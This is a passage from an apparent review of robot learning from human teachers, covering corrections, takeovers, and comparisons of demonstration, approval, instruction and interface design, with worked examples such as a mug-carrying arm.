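One remedy is for the robot to estimate how well the features it knows explain a correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method that Bobu and colleagues developed for this. When confidence is low, the robot can give the correction less weight, but this doesn't supply the missing feature.

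In another method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person teaches the feature separately by moving the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from above the laptop to the bare desk. A neural network then learns a number that falls along each of these traces. Someone must first put the robot in the bad position, so Ngui and colleagues collect traces with a virtual robot.

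Even these traces can be ambiguous. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may also change the arm's posture and move it away from the table's edge or from a cup next to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues' system, FERRET, therefore replays the same robot motion while the person rearranges objects in the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out of the mug's way, the arm's movement stays the same, so only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

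Ngui and colleagues tested this by placing a cup, which the robot did not need to avoid, beside the laptop. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when trained on traces in which the robot moved. When the laptop moved instead, a model with built-in measurements between the gripper and each object learned a feature close to the correct one. Two graph networks, which had to learn those relations, avoided too wide an area, and FERL could not link the feature to the laptop.

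In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. After training on traces for both kinds of cup, the graph networks did well, with almost no error for the closed cup. FERL treated the two cups alike because its input did not include whether a cup was open.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop to teach the robot. Many would probably move the laptop just to protect it. Scene edits also cannot show the robot that its arm is moving too fast, but correcting its motion can.

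### When nobody takes over

HG-DAgger, the variant of DAgger in which the teacher can take over from the robot, learns from the teacher's actions during takeovers and discards the rest of the run. A robot trained this way can learn to recover from bad situations without learning to avoid them.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use the rest as well. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the teacher has a standard of "good enough" and takes over as soon as the robot falls below it. The teacher doesn't mind if the robot acts differently from how they would have acted, provided it meets the standard. The learner gives every action in every state a cost, C, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each run adds three kinds of constraint:

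- C ≤ 0 for actions that the teacher let pass.
- C > 0 for actions shortly before a takeover.
- During a takeover, C is lower for the teacher's action than for any other.

The first two constraints use the timing of the takeover, and the third uses the steering. Training penalises each violation of these constraints in proportion to its size.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale car. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using features such as its distance from the nearest obstacle. Every method started with very bad settings and one full example drive. In each round, a person supervised a short drive and took over to prevent collisions or jerky steering. EIL marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead.

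The paper reports that the car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of expert control. The longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), gives these figures for a sharp right turn:

| Method | Steps of human control | All steps, including the car's own | Jerkiness after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
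| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |

The first two columns count the steps needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, which behavioural cloning never managed. If 311 steps take about a minute, the person also spent two or three minutes watching. HG-DAgger needed even less human control than EIL on the real car, although EIL had needed less in simulation. EIL's advantage was smoother driving, whereas HG-DAgger, which had learned mostly from abrupt rescues, weaved. The test covered one corner and used a supervisor trained to intervene consistently, so a minute is not a safe estimate for an untrained owner.

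The supervisor's habits also affected learning in simulation. A supervisor who took over too readily kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, and one who rarely took over gave it too little to learn from. When a simulated expert judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

### Late takeovers and inattentive teachers

A fixed window before each takeover works only if the teacher reacts promptly. Suppose the mug arm turns towards the laptop at step 20. If the owner takes over at step 25, a 15-step window covers steps 11 to 25 and includes the wrong turn. If the owner is reading a message and takes over at step 50, the window covers steps 36 to 50. The arm then learns that the turn at step 20 was good enough and that the later movements were bad, although they may have been reasonable once it had turned.

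The steering in a late takeover also teaches the robot how to escape from above the keyboard instead of how to avoid going there. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. When they trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data, its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

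EIL could do even worse, as Zhu and colleagues found when they had a person supervise simulated cars and intervene less promptly as the policy improved. On a four-lane highway, the car trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. It had learned to treat too many risky situations as acceptable, and it drove faster than cars trained with the other methods in the main comparison. On a roundabout, however, EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger (30% against 36%), so late intervention does not always cancel the benefit of learning from the times when the person does not intervene.

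Zhu and colleagues' own method asks the supervisor to rate each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already become unavoidable. It then compares stretches of driving: if a supervisor took over during one stretch and an equally strict or stricter supervisor let another pass, the first must have been worse. This avoids blaming every step before a late takeover equally. The failure rate on the highway fell to 34% with the supervisor's own ratings, and to 58% when the algorithm instead used the level of delay that the researchers had asked for.

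Mistakes in interpreting silence are harder to correct, because there is no takeover to rate when the teacher isn't paying attention. Suppose an attentive teacher stays silent after 95% of good movements and 10% of bad ones. Silence is then 9.5 times as likely after a good movement as after a bad one. If the teacher watches only half the time, silence follows 97.5% of good movements and 55% of bad ones, so it is only about 1.8 times as likely after a good movement.

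The problem gets worse if the learner treats successive steps as separate pieces of evidence. Ten silent steps would then appear to favour "all good" over "all bad" by about 300 to 1. But if the owner either watched all ten or was out of the room for all ten, the correct odds are only 1.6 to 1. A learner that doesn't model whether the owner is paying attention can therefore become very confident while nobody is watching.

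*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to intervene instead of assuming a fixed standard. People compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and are more likely to intervene if the difference in value exceeds a threshold. So an owner who expects the arm to turn away at the last moment may stay silent while it heads for the laptop. This makes silence weaker evidence of approval, but the model still requires information about whether the owner was looking.

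### Preferences before and after the correction

The moments around a correction can also supply comparisons, without anyone having to judge a single movement as good or bad. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a real robot arm moving objects. Each correction gave them two kinds of pair to compare.

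For the period after the person stepped in, they matched 30 points on the corrected path with 30 points on the path the robot had planned, and ranked each corrected point above its counterpart. For the period before, they tried assuming either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or that it improved to a peak and then got worse. The second assumption seems more natural in the mug task, since the arm may pick up the mug correctly before heading for the laptop.

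Wang and Fitzgerald used the pairs to train models of how much people value each moment. They then tested whether the models could infer where the person wanted the object to go, and predict how soon the person would step in. During model selection, the errors were as follows, with lower figures better:

| Source of the pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
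| After: matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: steadily worse | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: peak, then worse | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The first error measures how far the model's probabilities for possible goals are from probabilities centred on the true goal. The corrected path better predicted what people wanted, while the approach to the correction better predicted when they would act. Combining the two did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections the model had not seen, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either test. The simpler assumption about the approach also did better than the peak, perhaps because the learner had to guess where each peak was.

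The study did not use these values to control a robot, so it doesn't show that the robot would need fewer corrections afterwards. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) trains a policy directly on a similar comparison. It pairs the movement the robot was about to make with the person's correction from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer the correction.

### Takeovers in real-robot reinforcement learning

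Imitation and preference methods both assume that the person's correction was an improvement. Reinforcement learning can check that assumption against the result. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that does this on real robot arms.

The researchers first trained an image classifier to recognise success and supply the reward, and recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised while a person watched and took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or ran into trouble. The system kept demonstrations in one store and practice data in another, and drew half of each training batch from each. Takeovers went into both stores, while the robot's own actions went only into the second. The smaller store of human data therefore had a large influence on training, but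 the policy could still move away from the person's actions if others earned more reward.

HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time on every task tested, including fitting memory cards into a motherboard and assembling a shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and threading a timing belt took 6. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%, and its successful runs averaged 9.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. For knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers gave demonstrations but no corrections, because a person could not usefully correct such a fast movement.

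They found that short, specific corrections worked best, with the robot exploring on its own in between. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the learner overestimate the value of the states it reaches. If the owner rescues the mug and places it in the rack every time the arm heads for the laptop, the arm keeps receiving reward after a bad approach. It may learn to rate that approach highly, even though the approach would fail without the rescue.

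*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well HIL-SERL learned. It recommends that the operator complete the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator should let it explore until time runs out, and give another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. A single operator did all the training, and the paper concedes that operators cannot follow these rules strictly.

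Later papers also question the quality of takeovers. *ROVE* (2026) treats them as a mixture of good and bad data, because humanoids are hard for people to steer and the handover can make the robot's hands jump. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the job of intervening to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person stands by for safety.

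The advice to let a robot explore its mistakes applies only when safety limits make those mistakes harmless. If the arm is carrying a dripping mug towards a laptop, the owner should stop it, even if that slows learning. Alternatively, the owner can let it practise with an empty mug and a closed cardboard box in place of the laptop.

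## Choosing a teaching method for a given task and teacher

The owner of the mug arm could press a button, push the forearm, give an instruction or lead the arm round the laptop. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons say in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that researchers often choose among such methods by how much information each gives the learner, without examining how people cope with providing it. A few studies have had people teach by more than one method. Most are small and use simple simulated tasks, but they reveal difficulties that simulated teachers do not have.

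### Performing the task or judging attempts

In 2011, Knox and colleagues had 16 undergraduates teach two simulated tasks, both by demonstration and by approval. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine rocks back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Students demonstrated by steering with the keyboard. They gave approval or disapproval by pressing one key to reward the learner and another to punish it, and a version of TAMER learned from the presses. Both learners generalised by looking up the most similar situations they had stored, so the comparison was mainly between the teaching signals.

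Demonstration gave better results than approval on both tasks, but there was almost no difference among students using their second method. Approval seemed to work better once the student had steered the cart or the car. The evidence is weak, because a coin toss decided the order and only two students in Cart Pole and four in Mountain Car gave approval second.

The instructions may have mattered too. After the first 11 students, the researchers began telling people to give feedback often. Approval then worked better on both tasks, but so did demonstration, which the new advice did not cover. The later students may therefore have been better teachers. In an earlier Mountain Car study, the researchers had prepared people more thoroughly and announced high scores for them to beat, and performance during that training came much closer to what the demonstrators achieved. Knox and colleagues did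 not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

They tentatively conclude that people need more preparation to teach by approval than by steering, because people know steering with keys from video games but aren't used to rewarding and punishing a car. Steering also shows the teacher how the task works, so they recommend that people perform a new task, or watch somebody do it well, before judging attempts at it. For example, a teacher could lead the mug arm round the laptop once before using the button to judge its attempts.

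The order effect also complicates later studies. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues warn in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) that reusing the same people biases an experiment because they learn how the agent behaves. Giving each person only one method avoids this, but then differences between people can be mistaken for differences between methods.

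### Three ways to teach a humanoid

The most informative comparison on a physical robot comes from a thesis by Suay (2016). Thirty-one people taught a Nao, a small humanoid, to clear crawling toy bugs off a table. The robot could pick up a bug from one marked spot, sweep a bug towards that spot, or wait. Each person spent ten minutes on each of three methods, in an order that varied between groups:

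- In Interactive Reinforcement Learning, people rewarded or punished the robot's last action and could narrow down its choices for the next one.
- In Behavior Networks, they moved the robot's arms by hand, and the robot built a plan from the movements and the conditions in which they occurred.
- In Confidence-Based Autonomy, the robot asked for help when it was unsure. People picked the next action from a list on a screen, or corrected the last one.

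People taught the pick-up and the sweep most accurately with Confidence-Based Autonomy. The best robot taught with rewards learned the right action for only about 22% of positions on the table. Nobody managed to teach the sweep by moving the robot's arms. Some robots taught that way still scored 77.1% overall, but only because they waited wherever they had learned no movement, and waiting was the right choice in 77.1% of positions.

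The robot's slowness partly explains the poor result with rewards. A pick-up took about nine seconds and a sweep about five, so ten minutes allowed at most 67 pick-ups or 120 sweeps. Suay had divided the camera image into only 100 squares for this method, but that still left 300 combinations of square and action. Many participants saw no improvement until the end, and some stopped giving rewards or changed their strategy. The researchers, who knew how the algorithms worked, could teach the task with each of the three methods within the same ten-minute limit.

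People used rewards as the algorithm expected, rewarding most correct actions and punishing most wrong ones. The assumptions behind the other two methods did not hold. People who taught by moving the robot's arms gave it accidental rules, such as picking up after every sweep even when no bug was there. With Confidence-Based Autonomy, several people corrected an action only after the robot had moved on to the next. A signal can therefore come naturally to people but teach a robot too slowly to be useful. The study cannot show how much of each result came from the signal, because the algorithm and interface changed too.

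In a separate experiment, Suay trained the Nao to sort objects into cups using rewards, with or without guidance that limited the robot's next action. Guidance cut the average training time from 18 to 14 minutes when the robot had few situations to distinguish, and from 55 to 31 minutes when it had many. Each average covers only three trials by one expert, so the figures are rough.

### Naming the right action or judging the last one

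*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared approval with instructions in Mountain Car. Twenty university students took part, ten in each group. The researchers first explained the best strategy to all of them. The car made a move every half second. One group could agree or disagree with the last move, which added 1 to the car's reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other group could press a key for "left" or "right", and the car obeyed.

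The instructions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. People giving instructions also responded on more than twice as many steps as people giving judgements, and on almost twice the share of steps available to them. Bignold and colleagues conclude that people giving instructions were willing to help for longer, although both groups were about equally content with how much time they had spent.

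The paper counts any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, which is the p-value of one of its comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps are significant, but the difference in the share of steps (p = 0.11) is not. Each student taught for only one episode, so the study does not show which group would still be helping after a week.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused the gap in accuracy. The car should accelerate in its current direction of travel, so the best action usually stays the same for many steps, and a late "right" is still correct. A late "good" refers to a different move. Suppose an untrained car chooses at random among its three actions, only one of which is right, and every response arrives one step late. A judgement that was correct for the previous move also fits the new one with probability

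(1/3)² + (2/3)² ≈ 0.56.

If the best direction changes once in 20 steps, a late instruction is still correct 95% of the time, 1.7 times as often as late approval or disapproval. Delay alone could therefore produce a gap close to the one in the study. If the best action changed at every step, late instructions would be unreliable too.

But delay cannot be the only reason. In the master's thesis *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kircher (2019) had five people train a simulated taxi to collect passengers and bring them to a goal. An arrow showed where the taxi was about to go, so people could judge or replace the move before it happened. With 1.2 seconds between moves, the taxi delivered all its passengers in an average of 7.2 out of 7.6 training episodes when people gave instructions, compared with 1.8 out of 12 when they gave approval and disapproval. A "no" gives the taxi less information than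 "left". Instructions also steered the taxi directly during training, but taxis trained with instructions still did better in later tests without a teacher.

Kircher's other experiments show how much such results depend on the software. The table gives the success rate after training, when nobody was helping:

| Task | Teachers | Approval and disapproval | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, first version | 5 people | 18.4% | 90.2% |
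| Mountain Car, second version | 5 other people | 72% | 75% |
| Lunar Lander | Kircher | 0% | 83.6% |

In the first version of Mountain Car, a few mistaken judgements could leave the car stuck going in one direction. Kircher then changed how the learner represented situations and actions, and the gap nearly disappeared. The problem had not appeared with simulated teachers, because they never changed how they gave feedback. With so few participants, differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

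The second version also gives one reason to prefer approval. People gave significantly fewer judgements towards the end of training, as the car improved, but Kircher could not show a similar drop in instructions. A person has to watch the car to judge it, but some participants may have kept giving instructions without noticing that the car no longer needed them.

Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently, is much harder for a novice, because someone who doesn't yet know how to land can't say which engine to fire. Two people without experience tried to teach a lander that also learned from the task's own reward, and both failed, whether they used approval or instructions. When they tried again a week later, one used instructions to train a lander that succeeded in 44% of tests.

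### Newtonian Action Advice

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) designed an algorithm to make giving instructions less frustrating. It treats an instruction like a push on a moving object. When the teacher says "right", the learner immediately goes right and continues for a set number of steps, after which "friction" ends the push. The learner stores the instruction for every state it passes through along the way, and follows it again whenever it returns to one of them. A newer instruction replaces an older one. In states without a stored instruction, the learner chooses actions by ordinary reinforcement learning.

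The designer sets S by multiplying how long an instruction should last by how often the learner makes a decision. If an instruction should last 3 seconds and the learner decides twice a second, S is 6.

Krening and Feigh first tested the algorithm with simulated teachers on a grid where a rescuer must fetch an injured person while avoiding a radiation leak. With S at 5, the instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the rescuer to finish in 10 steps from the first attempt. Four instructions produced a 12-step route that stayed further from the radiation, and the rescuer kept to it even though it earned slightly less reward. This would suit the owner of the mug arm, whose wishes the task reward does not reflect. But if the laptop moves, the arm will be in new states, for which it has no stored instructions.

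Longer pushes could also make the rescuer repeat a mistake. When a simulated teacher gave instructions on a random 20% of steps, the rescuer stored some of them in places where they sent it into a wall, and it kept hitting the wall for many episodes. A person watching would have corrected this quickly, but an owner who gives an instruction and then leaves the room would not.

Krening and Feigh then had 24 people, aged 18 to 62, train two learners by voice. One learner used Newtonian Action Advice, and participants told it "up", "down", "left" or "right". The other used Policy Shaping, which treats approval as evidence about the right action. Participants praised or criticised it in their own words, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. Half the participants started with each learner.

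People found Newtonian Action Advice significantly less frustrating (p = 0.005). They also rated it as more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond and better at the task. It earned more reward and took less time to train. The number of remarks people made did not differ significantly.

Participants' comments in Feigh and Krening's *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* suggest why. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving praise and criticism, especially when the rescuer was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Others did not understand how the learner would use their criticism, or wanted to give it more detailed help.

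The experiment varied the learning algorithm along with the kind of signal. Newtonian Action Advice obeys instructions at once, whereas Policy Shaping uses praise and criticism only to change the odds of each action. In a follow-up study, another 24 beginners trained four learners that all took instructions. One followed each instruction for five steps, one followed it for a single step, one sometimes ignored instructions, and one waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step learner the least frustrating and the delayed one the most. Some of the frustration with praise and criticism may therefore have come from a learner that did not visibly respond. The first study also made instructions easy to give, because people could see the whole map and usually knew the best route.

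### How much effort each method takes

Koppol and colleagues measured the effort of teaching separately from its results. They recruited 144 people online, half for a lunar-landing task and half for captioning images. In the landing task, each person taught in four ways:

- landing the craft themselves with four keys
- giving a recorded attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- picking the better of two attempts
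- marking the best part of an attempt with a slider

While teaching, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slower response meant that the teaching was taking up more of their attention. They also rated their mental effort, frustration and how easy each method was to use.

Marking the best part of an attempt was the most demanding and least usable method in both tasks. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and demonstrating were the least demanding and most usable. (Koppol and colleagues call the marking task "Evaluating", so a quick reading of their results could suggest, wrongly, that approval is the most tiring method.)

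The findings may not apply to a robot arm with many joints, which is harder to control than a lander with four keys. Participants also responded to five prepared questions for each method instead of training a learner, so the study did not measure boredom after an hour or frustration with a robot that keeps making the same mistake. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down judged a whole attempt, whereas someone training a robot with TAMER may have to judge one movement after another.

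### Which advantages of approval hold up

Before their experiment, Knox and colleagues listed four advantages they expected approval to have over demonstration. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Expected advantage | Evidence from human teachers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The same two buttons work for any task | True by design, but these studies did not measure whether it saves time or mistakes | Benefit assumed |
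| The teacher needs less skill | People trained a game-playing learner that beat them, but students seemed to judge better after performing the task | Supported in one game |
| Teaching takes less mental effort | Thumbs and demonstrations were both among the least demanding methods | Measured, no clear advantage |
| The teacher sees what the learner has learned | Clearer than with demonstration in Mountain Car, but not in Cart Pole | Measured, mixed results |

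Most of these experiments used tasks that participants could easily do or gave them the solution beforehand, so they could not show whether approval helps a teacher who cannot do the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that judging may require less knowledge of what each control does but more knowledge of which overall courses of action are good.

Approval doesn't clearly take less effort than giving instructions. In Kircher's three studies with five participants each, people found instructions easier in 11 of 15 questionnaires and approval easier in two.

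Demonstrators see their own actions rather than the learner's, so they can miss the learner's weaknesses. In Mountain Car, policies learned from demonstrations consistently did worse than the demonstrations, while policies learned from approval did about as well as they had during teaching. In Cart Pole, the gap between performance during and after teaching was similar in size for both methods, but the approval-trained policy did better after teaching than during it.

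People can watch a robot learn and still misjudge how well it performs. When people taught Suay's humanoid with rewards, their satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.16 with the robot's accuracy, compared with 0.39 for Confidence-Based Autonomy. Demonstrators can also get much of the benefit of watching the robot by letting it run on its own after every few demonstrations.

### Five questions for choosing a method

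The following questions are based on these results and on the requirements of each learning algorithm. The studies support some of the individual answers, but none tested the questions as a set.

A teacher who can do the task should normally start with a demonstration or instructions, because the robot can then learn what is right without having to search for it. A teacher who can only recognise a good result can judge the robot's attempts or compare them. If the teacher can't recognise a good result either, more feedback won't help, and the robot needs a different teacher or an automatic test of success.

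**Can the teacher control this robot's body?** Someone who can carry a mug may not be able to steer a robot arm's seven joints with a controller. Leading the arm by hand might still work. If it doesn't, the teacher can say "left" or push the arm, which only requires indicating a direction, or give approval, which requires no control at all. To use a spoken "left", the robot must be able to turn it into joint movements by itself.

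**Can the teacher judge an action at once, or only at the end?** TAMER and COACH suit a teacher who can judge each action immediately, for instance by seeing that the robot is moving a mug towards a laptop. If the problem shows only later, as when cups stacked too closely in a rack fail to dry, the teacher can score whole runs or compare them. The robot then has to work out which earlier action mattered. If the robot makes several decisions a second and the best action stays the same for a while, instructions are more reliable than judgements of individual actions.

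**How much damage can the robot's errors do?** When a robot is taught by approval, it usually learns that an action is wrong only after doing it. Suppose a robot arm has eight possible routes, of which one is right and two cross a laptop. If it tries routes in random order until its owner approves of one, each crossing route has an even chance of coming up before the right one, so the arm crosses the laptop once on average. If one crossing in 20 ruins a $1,000 laptop, teaching by approval causes an average of $50 in damage, which a careful demonstration avoids. When errors are expensive, the robot should start from demonstrations, with firm limits on its movements, and practise with harmless objects or in simulation.

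**How much time does the teacher have?** The robot's speed limits how many judgements a person can give. If every action takes nine seconds, the teacher can judge at most 400 in an hour. Cowling's 100 demonstrations took less than half an hour of recorded movement, though setting up each attempt took extra time. In Kircher's taxi task, training took an average of 6.1 minutes with instructions and 8.6 with approval at the slower speed. Approval is better suited to occasional adjustments once the robot mostly works, since the teacher can respond less as it improves.

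The answers can conflict. An owner who can't control the arm might prefer to teach it by approval, but letting the robot explore is too risky with a full mug near a laptop. Avoiding damage should then take priority. The owner could ask a more skilled person to give the first demonstrations, then use approval for smaller preferences such as the arm's speed.

The head-to-head studies date from 2011 to 2022 and did not use the large pretrained models that many robots now run on. These models may save the teacher time by needing fewer demonstrations, as in Cowling's tests. They may also let the teacher give instructions with less effort, if the robot follows them.

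### Choosing for a hand, a cleaner and a car

A robot hand with 16 joints has to unscrew the lid of a jar. Most people can do this with their own hand, but they can't steer 16 joints with a joystick. They can see whether the lid has come off, but would struggle to say whether the third finger should have bent a little less. Even if each joint could only bend, straighten or stay still, the hand would have 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations of movements at every step, so learning from approval alone would take far too long.

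An operator with a sensor glove could record the first demonstrations if the software can convert human finger positions into movements of the robot's fingers. The hand could then practise on a plastic jar, with a camera to detect success and the operator taking over when the hand gets stuck. Luo and colleagues' success with this combination of methods supports the approach, although they used robot arms. Once the hand can open jars, its owner can compare recordings to choose a gentler grip.

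If nobody can control the robot hand well enough to demonstrate the task, people can instead compare short recordings of a simulated hand. This requires less skill but many more attempts, and the learned behavior may not transfer fully to the real hand.

A household cleaning robot presents almost the opposite problem. Its owner can clean a floor and can probably steer the robot from a phone, but bought it to avoid doing either. The owner is often out while it works and sees only the result. Most errors, such as missing a patch under the table, do little harm, but a wet mop can damage a wool rug.

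General advice suits this owner best. "Never mop the rug" takes a few seconds to say and applies on every run, and Sumers and colleagues found that descriptions work better than instructions when the learner will face many situations alone. The rug rule should be a limit that the robot can't unlearn. The owner can steer the robot through an awkward corner once. Occasional approval or disapproval can then adjust preferences, such as whether to clean the kitchen first. The robot should treat silence as no information, because it usually means nobody was watching.

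When an owner approves or disapproves of a whole cleaning run, the robot has to guess why. If the owner presses the minus button because the robot woke the baby, the robot might conclude that it cleaned the nursery badly. A short instruction such as "not during naps" would prevent this misunderstanding.

In a driving task, the teacher can usually do the task, control the vehicle and judge its driving from moment to moment. The teacher could therefore use approval and disapproval, but errors on a public road are too dangerous for this to be the main method. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 11 metres in the 0.8 seconds that a person may take to press a button, and pressing the disapproval button doesn't steer the car.

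Training should therefore start with recorded driving that includes recoveries from small errors, followed by supervised practice in a simulator or on a closed track. The supervisor can take over with the normal controls. The system should record how late each takeover came, because Zhu and colleagues found in simulated driving that late takeovers can mislead the learner.

A passenger who can't drive could still help teach a self-driving car by choosing the smoother of two recorded rides. That choice depends on comfort, which passengers can judge well. They may misjudge safety, because a car can follow another too closely for hours without an accident.

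## Designing the interface through which people teach

If an engineer gives the mug arm only a plus and a minus button, its owner will use them to say more than "right" and "wrong". Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) with Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake.

### One reward channel, several messages

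Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. If they clicked on an object first, the message was about that object. The researchers told them they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie used Q-learning, which treated every message as a reward for what had just happened.

Many participants tried to give instructions anyway, by rewarding the object they wanted Sophie to use next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last. Fifteen people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, when there was no reason yet to praise it.

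The learning algorithm credits such a reward to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the trainer gives the bowl +1 to mean "pick this up". With the game's learning rate of 0.3 and all value estimates at zero, the estimated value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while that of picking up the bowl stays at zero.

Participants also gave more reward than punishment. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most people favored reward even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Seventeen of the 18 still taught Sophie to bake, so a single channel can be enough in a small game.

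In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed the algorithm so that people could also guide Sophie's next action. Learning improved significantly on several measures in a new user study. Guidance also shortened training in Suay's trials with a humanoid. Some of the benefit must come from the extra information in the guidance, so these results do not show how much cleaner the rewards became.

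### What people would do without a fixed interface

For *Teaching is a Process*, Bernhard Hilpert, Kim Baraka and Joost Broekens asked 34 people how they would help a robot learn, without giving them any controls. The participants watched videos of a simulated cleaning robot and of a simulated arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. They saw each robot early, midway and late in its training, which produced 204 answers. The researchers found five kinds of signal:

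- evaluative feedback, such as rewards and penalties
- corrective advice, such as telling the arm to slow down
- demonstration of the movement
- information about the task or surroundings, such as a map of the furniture
- withholding, which means deliberately holding back so that the robot can practise or show what it has learned

Some people wanted to change the robot or the task instead. They suggested a better gripper, an extra sensor or fewer vases in the room.

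Participants watched but did not teach. They did not have to steer the arm through a demonstration and never saw a robot ignore good advice, so they may have suggested more kinds of help than they would use. The study is better evidence of what people may want to tell a robot than of how often they would do it.

### One control for each meaning

The simplest remedy for mixed messages is to give each common meaning its own control. A separate encouragement button has kept encouragement out of the praise, and a "do this next" button should do much the same for guidance.

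In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues argue that people should be able to control a robot's actions as well as judge them. In their study, a teacher supervised a robot that helped children with a learning task. The robot proposed each action before carrying it out, so the teacher could stop it or choose another. After 25 sessions with children, or about an hour and a half of teaching, the robot working alone chose its actions in similar proportions to the supervised robot. The study involved only one teacher and one task, so it provides little evidence about how other people would cope.

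An interface can have a separate control for each meaning without having a separate button for each action. The robot had 655 possible actions, and the teacher chose among them by manipulating a picture of the scene on a screen. She sometimes made mistakes, so she also had a button for deleting examples from the learning data.

If the owner wants to demonstrate the task, the type of control also matters. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot three tasks by moving it by hand, steering it with a joystick or gesturing. Hand-guiding took the least effort and gave the best results on tasks where orientation or contact mattered more, while the joystick was best for simply picking up a peg. Hand-guiding is the better starting point for the mug arm because a mug spills when it tilts.

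### Two buttons or a scale

A scale lets the owner distinguish a small mistake from a serious one, but people use scales inconsistently. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 online workers judged a robot arm as it reached for a button. Half chose "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. Each person saw the same 100 clips twice without being told. The last column below shows how often two answers would agree if people chose among the options at random with equal probability.

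| Type of answer | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People's scores were therefore fairly stable if the learner ignored small differences. But their standards shifted whether they used the scale or the buttons. Between the first and second viewing, 74 of the 90 people changed their average by more than half a point on the scale, or by more than 5 percentage points with the buttons.

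Yu and colleagues then used each person's answers to train a separate TAMER learner. Using the scores directly, after subtracting 5, gave no better results than the two buttons. Their method, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. When the learners controlled the real robot, those trained with STEADY earned an average of 4.22 points more than those trained with the buttons, on a task with possible totals from −50 to 14. A scale is therefore worth adding if the software also learns how each person uses it. Otherwise, two buttons are simpler and should work about as well.

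A continuous slider can also delay rewards. In Sophie's Kitchen, people had to drag a bar to the value they wanted before sending it, and Sophie kept acting in the meantime. If they spent time choosing between 0.6 and 0.7, the reward could arrive after the wrong action.

### Silence and delay

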